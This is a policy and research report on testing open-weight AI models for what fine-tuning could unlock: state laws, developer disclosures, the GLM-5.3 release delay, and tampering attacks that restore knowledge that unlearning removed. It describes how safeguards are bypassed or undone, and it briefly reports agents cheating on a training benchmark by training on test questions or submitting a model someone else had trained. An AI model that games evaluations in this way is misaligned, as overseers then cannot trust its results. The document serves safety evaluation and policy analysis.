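California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closest to explicitly requiring developers to test how their models could be adapted. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol explaining how their tests assessed the risks of modifications after training. They would also have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

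Under California's SB 1047, a fine-tuned copy would have counted as a new model, with its own responsible developer, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer's duties still extended to the copy. The threshold therefore gave developers a rough budget for fine-tuning in their tests, because a developer responsible for every modification below it would have good reason to test up to that level. Opponents objected that no developer can foresee everything that others will do with its weights. Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill, objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection applies to fine-tuning too, since a small model fine-tuned for one dangerous task would have fallen outside the bill.

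SB 53, which California passed the following year, relies on disclosure. Large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law lets them choose the tests and doesn't specifically require them to fine-tune a copy. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model. A developer therefore couldn't use that exclusion merely because another model already gives the same answers, which makes the law's baseline closer to internet search than to the best open-weight rival.

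New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could modify a model in ways that made critical harm more likely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The changes brought it close to California's law and emphasized published frameworks and incident reports.

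The table converts the limits for modifiers into the cost of renting H100s, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and the late-November price of $2.95 an hour for each H100. For SB 53, it gives the compute a modifier would have to use to count as a frontier developer itself.

| Rule | Level at which a modifier takes on a developer's duties | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines, compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | $69,000 |
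| Commission guidelines, applied to gpt-oss-120b | One third of the original run, or 700,000 H100-hours | $2.1 million |
| Commission guidelines, compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $6.9 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and more than $10 million | $62 million |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | $207 million |

Removing a model's refusals takes far less than any of these amounts. Even the well-resourced actor from the earlier budgets, with $12.7 million of computing, would exceed the European limits but neither of the Californian ones. Rules for modifiers will therefore miss most of the adaptations that worry evaluators, and people who plan an attack are unlikely to register as providers. If those adaptations are to be examined in advance, the original developer will have to do it.

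Federal guidance is voluntary. NIST's second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, issued in January 2025, covers open models and recommends thinking in terms of marginal risk. It advises developers to consider how malicious people might modify a model as well as how they might prompt it. Like the European Code, it lets developers set the budget.

### What developers have published

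Casper and colleagues looked at what developers report about five kinds of safeguard. Among organisations that released language models in 2025, they took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face and read the documents for each one's most popular model family.

| Safeguard | Families whose documents mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering or choosing training data for safety | 6 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
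| Tests of tampered versions | 1 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and derivatives | 0 |

Only gpt-oss had documents that reported tests of tampered versions. The documents for Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, Nemotron-Nano, Phi-4, GLM-4.5 and the other three families mentioned none. The researchers also found no such tests in reports on image and video generators that people often use for deepfakes. They caution that a developer may do something without writing it down, and that they didn't judge the quality of what developers reported. For instance, some of the six entries for training data consist of one to three sentences.

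On this basis they wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They published in 2026 but chose the models using download figures from 15 October 2025. The statement is well supported for the models they examined, but it isn't evidence about Gemma 4, DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3, Meta's Muse Glimmer or newer Nemotron models, all of which came later.

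A second review covers part of that gap. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches for testing open-weight models, because most existing practice assumes that the developer will keep the weights private. It also examined 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. A developer could test an adapted copy and still not meet another of the four, so these results don't show exactly how many ran such a test. But they suggest that OpenAI's example had not become normal practice eight months after gpt-oss came out. The two reviews are not fully independent, since Stephen Casper worked on both.

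Outside testing hasn't shown what Kimi K3 could do after fine-tuning, since the joint British and American assessment didn't include any. GLM-5.3 is a more revealing case because Z.AI publicly delayed releasing the weights on safety grounds.

Developers have little incentive to do more. Casper and colleagues point out that private companies gain little from developing safeguards for open-weight models, since every such safeguard will fail against enough effort. Publishing a test of an adapted model may be even less attractive. A bad result would embarrass the developer or delay the release, while a rival that ran no test would avoid both problems. A legal duty to test and publish would remove that disadvantage, but only if it applied to all developers of open-weight models.

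### The delay of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company promised to publish the weights once it had finished its safety evaluation and hardening. Axios reports that selected security partners would get access in controlled environments in the meantime.

The concern was hacking. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up training. Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks, so the surprise was about how much the ability grew. The card gives these results, with two closed models for comparison:

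| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (per cent solved) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (average score) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit (tasks solved out of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (tasks solved out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

The narrow lead on CyberGym means little because Z.AI ran each of the 1,507 tasks only once, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points. GLM-5.3 was roughly level with the two closed models at finding known flaws. It was well behind them at turning flaws into working attacks, though far ahead of GLM-5.2.

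*GLM-5.3*, a blog post by the technology company noze, explains that Z.AI adjusted the ExploitGym time limits for the speed at which each model produces text, so "two hours" is closer to an allowance of tokens than to two hours on a clock. Z.AI doesn't list the closed models among those it ran on this test, so the closed models' figures probably come from elsewhere and may not be strictly comparable.

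Z.AI's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3, another open-weight model, is more useful for judging marginal risk, because Z.AI itself ran both models on ExploitGym. Kimi K3 solved 36 tasks under the two-hour limit and 70 under the six-hour limit, compared with 105 and 130 for GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 83.3 per cent, only 1.2 points less than GLM-5.3. A developer that looked only at CyberGym could have concluded that the release would add almost nothing, even though the ExploitGym results suggested a large addition.

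GLM-5.3 is also an example of adaptation. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to the card, all its gains came from later training. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes that training as more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments. Within about two months of releasing GLM-5.2, Z.AI had more than tripled its score on ExploitGym without pretraining a new model. Z.AI had advantages that an outsider would lack, including its own data and training software, and it hasn't said how much computing power it used. Still, the result shows that a test of GLM-5.2 as released would have greatly underestimated what a well-equipped team could make from the same base model. By contrast, gpt-oss's hacking scores barely moved after OpenAI trained it on 264 challenges.

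Z.AI delayed the release of the weights more than access to the model. DataNorth reports that by about 17 August, Z.AI was saying that all its subscription plans supported GLM-5.3, and was automatically sending requests for older versions to the new one. Opening its own service before releasing the weights was sensible, since Z.AI could still monitor and block users there. But it means that security partners had exclusive access only very briefly, if at all.

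Sources disagree about when Z.AI released the weights. Noze gives 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, while Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives 28 August. The model card has no release date. Z.AI may have created the page on the 25th and made it public on the 28th, but this is a guess. Either way, the weights were public by 28 August, at most ten working days after the announcement. OpenAI had allowed up to 14 working days just for changes requested by outside reviewers of its gpt-oss tests.

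Z.AI's card describes its cyber benchmarks in detail, including the software, time limits and steps to prevent cheating. It gives no results from the safety evaluation that caused the delay, and doesn't describe what the hardening changed. It also reports no test of a copy with its refusals removed or with further training in hacking. Readers can see how capable the released model is, but not whether two weeks of work made it harder to misuse. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic later got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques in most of their simulated attacks, which suggests that the hardening did little to stop even unskilled users.

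Removing the model's refusals would probably add little to its cyber scores, which show that it already attempts the tasks. The scores don't show how much better the model would become with more training, which Z.AI could have estimated from any copies it saved during its own training run.

Z.AI presented the release as a benefit to defenders. According to Axios, the company said GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, and both companies had a commercial interest in the argument.

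Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model, and its licence sets few limits on either. Noze describes the licence as close to the permissive MIT licence, with an explicit right to fine-tune. The one added condition is that companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a Z.AI security review before using the model commercially. This might affect a few giant cloud providers, which already have security teams and reputations to protect, but it does not apply to a small group that downloads the weights.

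Size is a more serious obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and Cornelißen puts the minimum memory at 217 gigabytes. Its Hugging Face page shows 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, but only three fine-tuned ones. This fits the expectation that few people can afford to retrain the largest models, though the page doesn't include versions that people keep private.

### Release zones

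Tse and colleagues, three of whose co-authors work for Z.AI, wrote their framework after this episode. It sorts open-weight models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, including for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of public feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users, or offer the model online while evaluation continues |
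| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

Developers will find it hard to meet the condition for green without testing an adapted model. They can't know that the risk from a maliciously fine-tuned version is acceptable unless they have made one or found good evidence from a similar model. Under the framework, developers should also repeat the affected tests after a material change in training methods, which would cover the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

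The framework recommends basing the amount of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one at the same level needs standardised tests, and one well below needs only lighter measures. A single overall comparison wouldn't be enough for GLM-5.3, which was level with the best closed models at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. A developer would have to decide which skill determines the category. The framework doesn't attach scores to its categories, so two careful developers could put the same model in different ones.

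The yellow zone is harder to apply to open weights than it looks. When a staged release ends with publication, vetting and online access no longer limit who uses the model, so the model should meet the green standard by then. The delay before publication can help if the developer uses it to improve safeguards that survive fine-tuning, or if defenders use it to repair the flaws the model finds. Otherwise, the risk on the day of publication is about the same as it would have been without the delay.

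Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release and write that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is a statement Z.AI issued on 14 August, before it released the weights. That statement can show what the company planned, but not that it finished the evaluations or what they found. If Z.AI publishes a test of an adapted copy with its next frontier model, outsiders will be able to judge which zone that model belongs in.

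A model can also move into the red zone after publication, for example if someone finds a much better way to train it. The framework then relies on measures taken by others. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove dangerous versions and check who downloads other versions, but the framework acknowledges that restrictions on an original model often disappear when people upload modified copies.

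## Can a pre-release test set an upper limit?

To put a model in the green zone, a developer has to believe that even the most dangerous version anyone could make from it is acceptable. That is a belief about an upper limit on what the weights can do, but evaluators have only the scores from the methods they tried.

### The best method tried and the best method possible

Take a budget B, and let s(m) be the true score of the model that an adaptation method m produces. The upper limit at that budget is

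S*(B) = the largest s(m) over every method that costs no more than B.

Evaluators can try only some of those methods. The best true score they reach may equal S*(B) but can't exceed it, so their result is a lower bound on S*(B). In the invented example, biology training raised the model's score to 48. If an untried method would have reached 57 for the same money, evaluators who took 48 as the limit would have underestimated what the weights could reach.

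A measured score can still exceed the limit. Random error can raise the score, especially if evaluators report the highest of many noisy results. Evaluators may also have software or data that the imagined adapter couldn't get, in which case they have tested a larger budget than they stated.

A successful test does set an upper limit on cost. If evaluators reach a score of 48 for $100,000, someone with the same skills and data needs at most $100,000 to do it, and perhaps much less.

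Recent experiments with AI agents show how much the results of two methods can differ on the same budget. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to raise a small open-weight model's score on a test. The model had only been pretrained, and each agent had internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. The agents had to find data, choose a training method and write the code themselves. The benchmark combines four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice.

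In *TrainExplorer* (2026), researchers kept that budget but changed how the agent searched. GLM-5.2, working in Anthropic's coding software Claude Code, produced models with a weighted average score of 31.7 per cent. The researchers then split the work among several copies of GLM-5.2. One chose candidate methods from a library of more than 300 research papers, and others proposed, made and analysed changes to one part of the training at a time. The average rose to 39.0 per cent, and the score on the function-calling test rose from 47.9 to 92.0 per cent.

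Both systems had the same base models and chip time, although the library gave the second a head start. An evaluator who had seen only the first set of results would have missed almost half of what the models could learn about calling functions. The researchers attribute the gap to "strategy lock-in", in which an agent keeps refining its first training method. Claude Code switched strategies 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for the new system.

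### What a practical upper limit would require

An evaluator could accept all this and still argue that the true limit is close to the test result. That argument requires that the testers were at least as capable as anyone who might later fine-tune the model, that further effort had stopped producing gains, and that a safety margin covers whatever the testers missed.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss comes closest to meeting the first premise, although the team did no further pretraining and had little hacking data. The premise is reasonable for a hobbyist working alone in 2025. It fails for a state laboratory with unpublished data, and it becomes weaker for the hobbyist once a stronger team uploads its own version of the model.

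Numbers also favour the adapters. Suppose 200 teams work on a released model, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of finding a method much better than the developer's. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

Real teams copy one another, so their chances of success aren't independent. But to set an upper limit, the developer's team would still have to do better than the luckiest of them, which is much harder than doing better than a typical one.

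The second premise, that gains have levelled off, usually rests on a curve from one training run. Such a curve can show that more of the same training would add little, but it can't rule out that a different training recipe would have a higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found several recipe changes that raised the ceiling.

Better evidence of an upper limit would come from several teams that worked separately, used quite different methods and all stalled at about the same score. But the teams could still share a limitation. For example, if none of them had real zero-days to train on, their results would all level off for lack of data.

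The third premise is a safety margin. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers design buildings to withstand loads several times greater than those they expect. A developer could likewise hold back any model whose adapted version scored within 12 points of a capability threshold. If the threshold were 60, the invented model's score of 48 would be exactly at the edge of that margin.

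Engineers can set a safety margin because they have measured loads and materials for a long time. The equivalent for open-weight models would be a record of how much each model's best known score rose after its release. Suppose five earlier models gained 2, 4, 5, 9 and 21 points in their first year. A margin of 12 points would have covered four of them. If the next model is similar in kind to the earlier ones, it has a one-in-six chance of exceeding the largest gain so far. With n earlier models, the chance is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a developer would need records for 19 models to reduce the chance to 5 per cent.

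No such record exists, since gpt-oss was the only model in Casper and colleagues' review whose developer had published a test of a tampered version. Tse and colleagues argue that risk estimates for open weights are more uncertain than those for models behind a controlled interface, and that developers should report this uncertainty with their estimates. They don't say how large the margin of uncertainty is. They suggest that thresholds might rise if the wider community becomes good at spotting threats.

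### Can tampering tests supply the limit?

Elsewhere in their framework, Tse and colleagues make the stronger claim that tests of prompts and answers give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, whereas simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds". They cite Che and colleagues, whose experiments support the claim about lower bounds but not the one about upper bounds.

Che and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of dangerous biology and saved eight copies from each method during training. They also included one model that another group had published, for a total of 65. They tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five were prompt attacks, which change only the text the model receives. The other six tampered with the model itself by disturbing its internal activity,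 pruning its weights or fine-tuning it. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples.

The table shows scores on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and four of the eight methods. For each method, it uses the copy that best combined forgetting dangerous biology with keeping general ability.

| Model | Before attack (%) | After best prompt attack (%) | After best tampering attack (%) |
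|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting, a form of circuit-breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Tampering recovered far more capability than prompts did. For six of the eight methods, a single training step raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR was the most resistant, but the text its model produced was often not fluent.

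The better of two fine-tuning attacks, one low-rank and one full, did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder check, researchers from AISI ran their own prompt attack, which the rest of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues therefore describe fine-tuning results as conservative estimates of what prompt attacks can achieve. When they repeated the experiment with nine models, eight of which had extra training to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts.

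The fine-tuning score was usually "conservative", but AISI's attack exceeded it on five models. The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent cases would, because they all descend from one model and nearly all come in groups of eight that share an unlearning method.

The original Llama 3, which was not among the 65, is another exception. It reached 75 per cent under the best prompt attack but only 71 per cent under the best tampering attack. This row may be closer to an ordinary release than the other four, because most developers release models without having unlearned anything. Longer fine-tuning might well have passed 75 per cent, but that would mean the 16-step result wasn't an upper limit on fine-tuning either.

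The tests on unlearned models have the same weakness. After the best tampering attack, the RMU model scored 57 per cent, whereas a model of the same size and design had scored 70 per cent before unlearning. Tampering did not restore the original score for seven of the eight unlearning methods. Someone willing to train for thousands of steps could probably have raised the scores further.

Whether such a test can set an upper limit depends on what attackers can do to the model. If a provider keeps the weights private and sells no fine-tuning service, users can only write prompts, so evaluators who tamper with the model are using stronger attacks than users can. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use the same attacks as the evaluators, or stronger ones. To show that a small fine-tuning test bounds what larger ones can do, researchers would have to compare its results with those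 of stronger fine-tuning attacks left out of the test. Che and colleagues instead held out prompt attacks. They also found that results varied considerably between fine-tuning attacks, so the result of one is a poor predictor of another.

Tampering tests provide a lower bound on what a model could do after fine-tuning, and this bound is usually closer to the true limit than the one from prompting.

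### What changes after release

The limit also changes over time. Published weights stay available for years, and someone who spends $1 million on fine-tuning them later can use the computing, methods and data that exist by then.

Computing tends to get cheaper over long periods, although H100 rental prices rose in 2026. Suppose that over three years the cost of computing fell by 30 per cent a year and training methods became twice as efficient. One million dollars would then pay for work that costs about $5.8 million today, and someone with $171,000 could repeat a test that had cost the developer $1 million. The test's result would still be correct for the day of release, but three years later it would describe what someone with a much smaller budget could do.

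Stronger models can also supply training data for weaker ones, a method Anthropic examined in January 2026, but this doesn't always work. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on another model's successful solutions to hacking challenges, gpt-oss's scores hardly improved.

Skill may be the part of the budget that changes fastest. In earlier tests the evaluators had to supply machine-learning engineers, and anyone adapting a model would have had to do the same. Agents now do some of that work. In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model from Google's Gemma family to write short programs. Its first attempt ran out of time after almost six hours. The agent cut the training data to a tenth, tried again, fixed a missing-file error that had stopped the test from running, and used the remaining time for a longer final run. The Gemma model went from solving none of a sample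 of 20 problems to solving 37 per cent of 150. The agent cost $4.62 to run, and ten hours on an H100 cost about $30.

The table compares the best result in the original study, from March 2026, with the results that *TrainExplorer* listed in November. Each score is the weighted average over all the models and tests.

| How the models were trained | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.5 |
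| No further training, but solved examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (best in March) | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.9 |
| GLM-4.7 with ANDES, a tool for generating training data | 33.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding software | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | 39.0 |
| The developers' own instruction-trained versions | 51.1 |

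The best agents at first closed 36 per cent of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions, and eight months later they closed 72 per cent. The 18.1 per cent for solved examples suggests that some of that gain is only better formatting. The lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may be due to chance, because the March averages for agents that Rank and colleagues ran three times had standard deviations of roughly 1 to 5 points.

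Part of the progress comes from newer agent models, and much of the rest comes from better ways of organising their work. In March, the average score stayed at its starting level of 7.5 per cent when GLM-4.7 was the agent in an open-source coding tool. With ANDES, the same agent model raised it to 33.4 per cent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several other systems that raised scores on the benchmark by adding structure to the agent's work, and proposes generating large numbers of practice tasks to make future models better at post-training.

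Agents have done best on narrow targets with clear feedback. Even in the March study, one agent brought a Gemma model to 89 per cent on function calling, while Google's own instruction-trained version scored 67. The agent had trained its model for that one test, whereas Google had trained its version for many purposes. Someone adapting a model for an attack would also care about only one kind of task.

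The benchmark reports averages, but someone adapting a model would keep only the best run. The agent that reached 89 per cent averaged only about 31 per cent on function calling across all four models, and its results varied enormously.

None of this shows that agents can already train a frontier model to make weapons. The base models were tiny, the subjects were harmless and a computer could score the answers. On graduate-level science questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent, TrainExplorer's models averaged 32 per cent. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a model that someone else had already trained. Rank and colleagues used another language model to look for cheating, and they replaced the score of any run it flagged with the untrained model's score. Evaluators who use agents to adapt models would need similar checks.

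A provider of a closed agent could refuse to help with dangerous training, but that would offer limited protection, because the best result by an agent in the table came from GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download.

### The objection from unlimited training

The opposite objection is that evaluators learn little about a particular model's weights from a test with no stated limit on data or computing, because they could make nearly any model fail by training it for long enough. Another billion tokens of virology papers would probably raise almost any capable model's score on a virology test, even if the model had read the same papers in pretraining. For gpt-oss-120b, the computing would cost about $60. Without a limit, someone fine-tuning a model could overwrite every weight, and the final score would depend almost entirely on that training.

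The objection is right about the extreme case, but at the budgets researchers have tested, the starting weights still mattered a great deal. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning on biology barely changed the original Llama 3's performance. OpenAI's biology training raised gpt-oss's score by less than five points on each of the four main tests, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Higher quiz scores also might not mean more help for a novice in a laboratory.

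An evaluator can meet the rest of the objection by asking how much it costs to reach a given score from different starting points. These figures are invented:

| Starting point | Cheapest known way to score 60 |
|---|---|
| The new model | $200,000 |
| The best model already available to download | $500,000 |
| Training a model from scratch | $8 million |

On these figures, the release would save an adapter $300,000. This expresses marginal risk in money, and it stays meaningful even though every starting point eventually reaches 60. The saving is only an estimate, because each figure is an upper limit on the true cost and the difference between two of them could be too large or too small. If somebody later reached 60 with the older model for $150,000, the new model would have saved the adapter nothing.

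The objection is also not a reason to skip the test. If a cheap course of domain training makes a model dangerous, people who adapt the model can be expected to use that training. If the same training also makes already public models dangerous, that is an argument for release, but the developer has to train both the new model and the public ones to find out.

### Working without a proven limit

No test can show that a model cannot be made dangerous, but a developer can make a narrower claim that the evidence supports. For example, it could state that four engineers and two virologists, given eight weeks, $1 million of computing and specified types of data, reached a score of 48 by a given date. Readers could then judge how their own situation, or a likely attacker's, differs from the test team's.

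The remaining uncertainty matters less when the model scores far below the threshold. If the threshold is 60 and serious adaptation raises a model's score only to 20, the evaluators could have missed a great deal without changing the decision. If it raises the score to 58, one better recipe would be enough to cross the threshold.

Tests after release can show how fast that distance is shrinking. Tse and colleagues list changes in a developer's own methods as reasons to repeat them. Progress elsewhere, such as a better training agent, should be another reason. Ten hours of low-rank fine-tuning for gpt-oss-120b on eight H100s would cost about $236, so an institute could give each new generation of agents a dozen attempts for less than $3,000 in chip time. Secure handling and expert data would cost far more. The results could warn defenders, correct the margin for the next model and begin the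 record that developers now lack, though they couldn't bring the weights back. Tse and colleagues also suggest watching modified copies on public sites and patterns of abuse on similar closed models for indirect signs of what people adapting the model are doing.

Staged access lets more people search for methods while the developer can still change its release plans. Casper and colleagues see it as a way to notice unexpected uses and revise safeguards before the weights are public. Outside testers need to be able to fine-tune the model, since a chat window would let them try only prompts. Giving them the weights creates some risk of a leak, so a fine-tuning service on the developer's own machines may be safer, though it would restrict which methods they could try.

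### Positions on what the tests establish

OpenAI has presented its gpt-oss tests as an estimate of a rough upper bound, but it has also described the hacking results as probable lower bounds. Che and colleagues cite an OpenAI system card from December 2024 to support the view that tests reveal only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. OpenAI's comparisons of gpt-oss with o3 and rival open models are useful evidence of relative ability, but they don't establish a ceiling for any of the models.

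METR made no claim about adapters stronger than the adversary OpenAI had described. Its main remaining complaint was that the thresholds were unpublished. As a practical compromise, it suggested that developers regularly update concrete thresholds and share them with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation. Sharing them beforehand would matter even more where the limit is uncertain, because a developer could otherwise settle the doubt in its own favour after seeing the scores.

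Casper and colleagues think that enough training will defeat any model's safeguards. If they are right, there is no permanent limit on what fine-tuning can undo. They still consider tampering tests necessary, because tests of the unmodified model don't measure the risk from people who change it.

Many supporters of open release argue that it benefits defenders and users. CBS News reports that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories accepted that such models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. A supporter could add that requiring a proven upper limit would amount to a ban, because no finite test can prove one.

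The companies argued that openness helps people find and repair weaknesses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied a few days later that he thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have commercial interests, since several signatories sell chips or cloud computing and Anthropic sells access to closed models. The companies' argument is strongest for software flaws, which defenders can find with the same model and then patch. It is weaker for biology, where giving defenders a better model does not by itself produce a vaccine, and where underestimating what adapters could do would be harder to correct.
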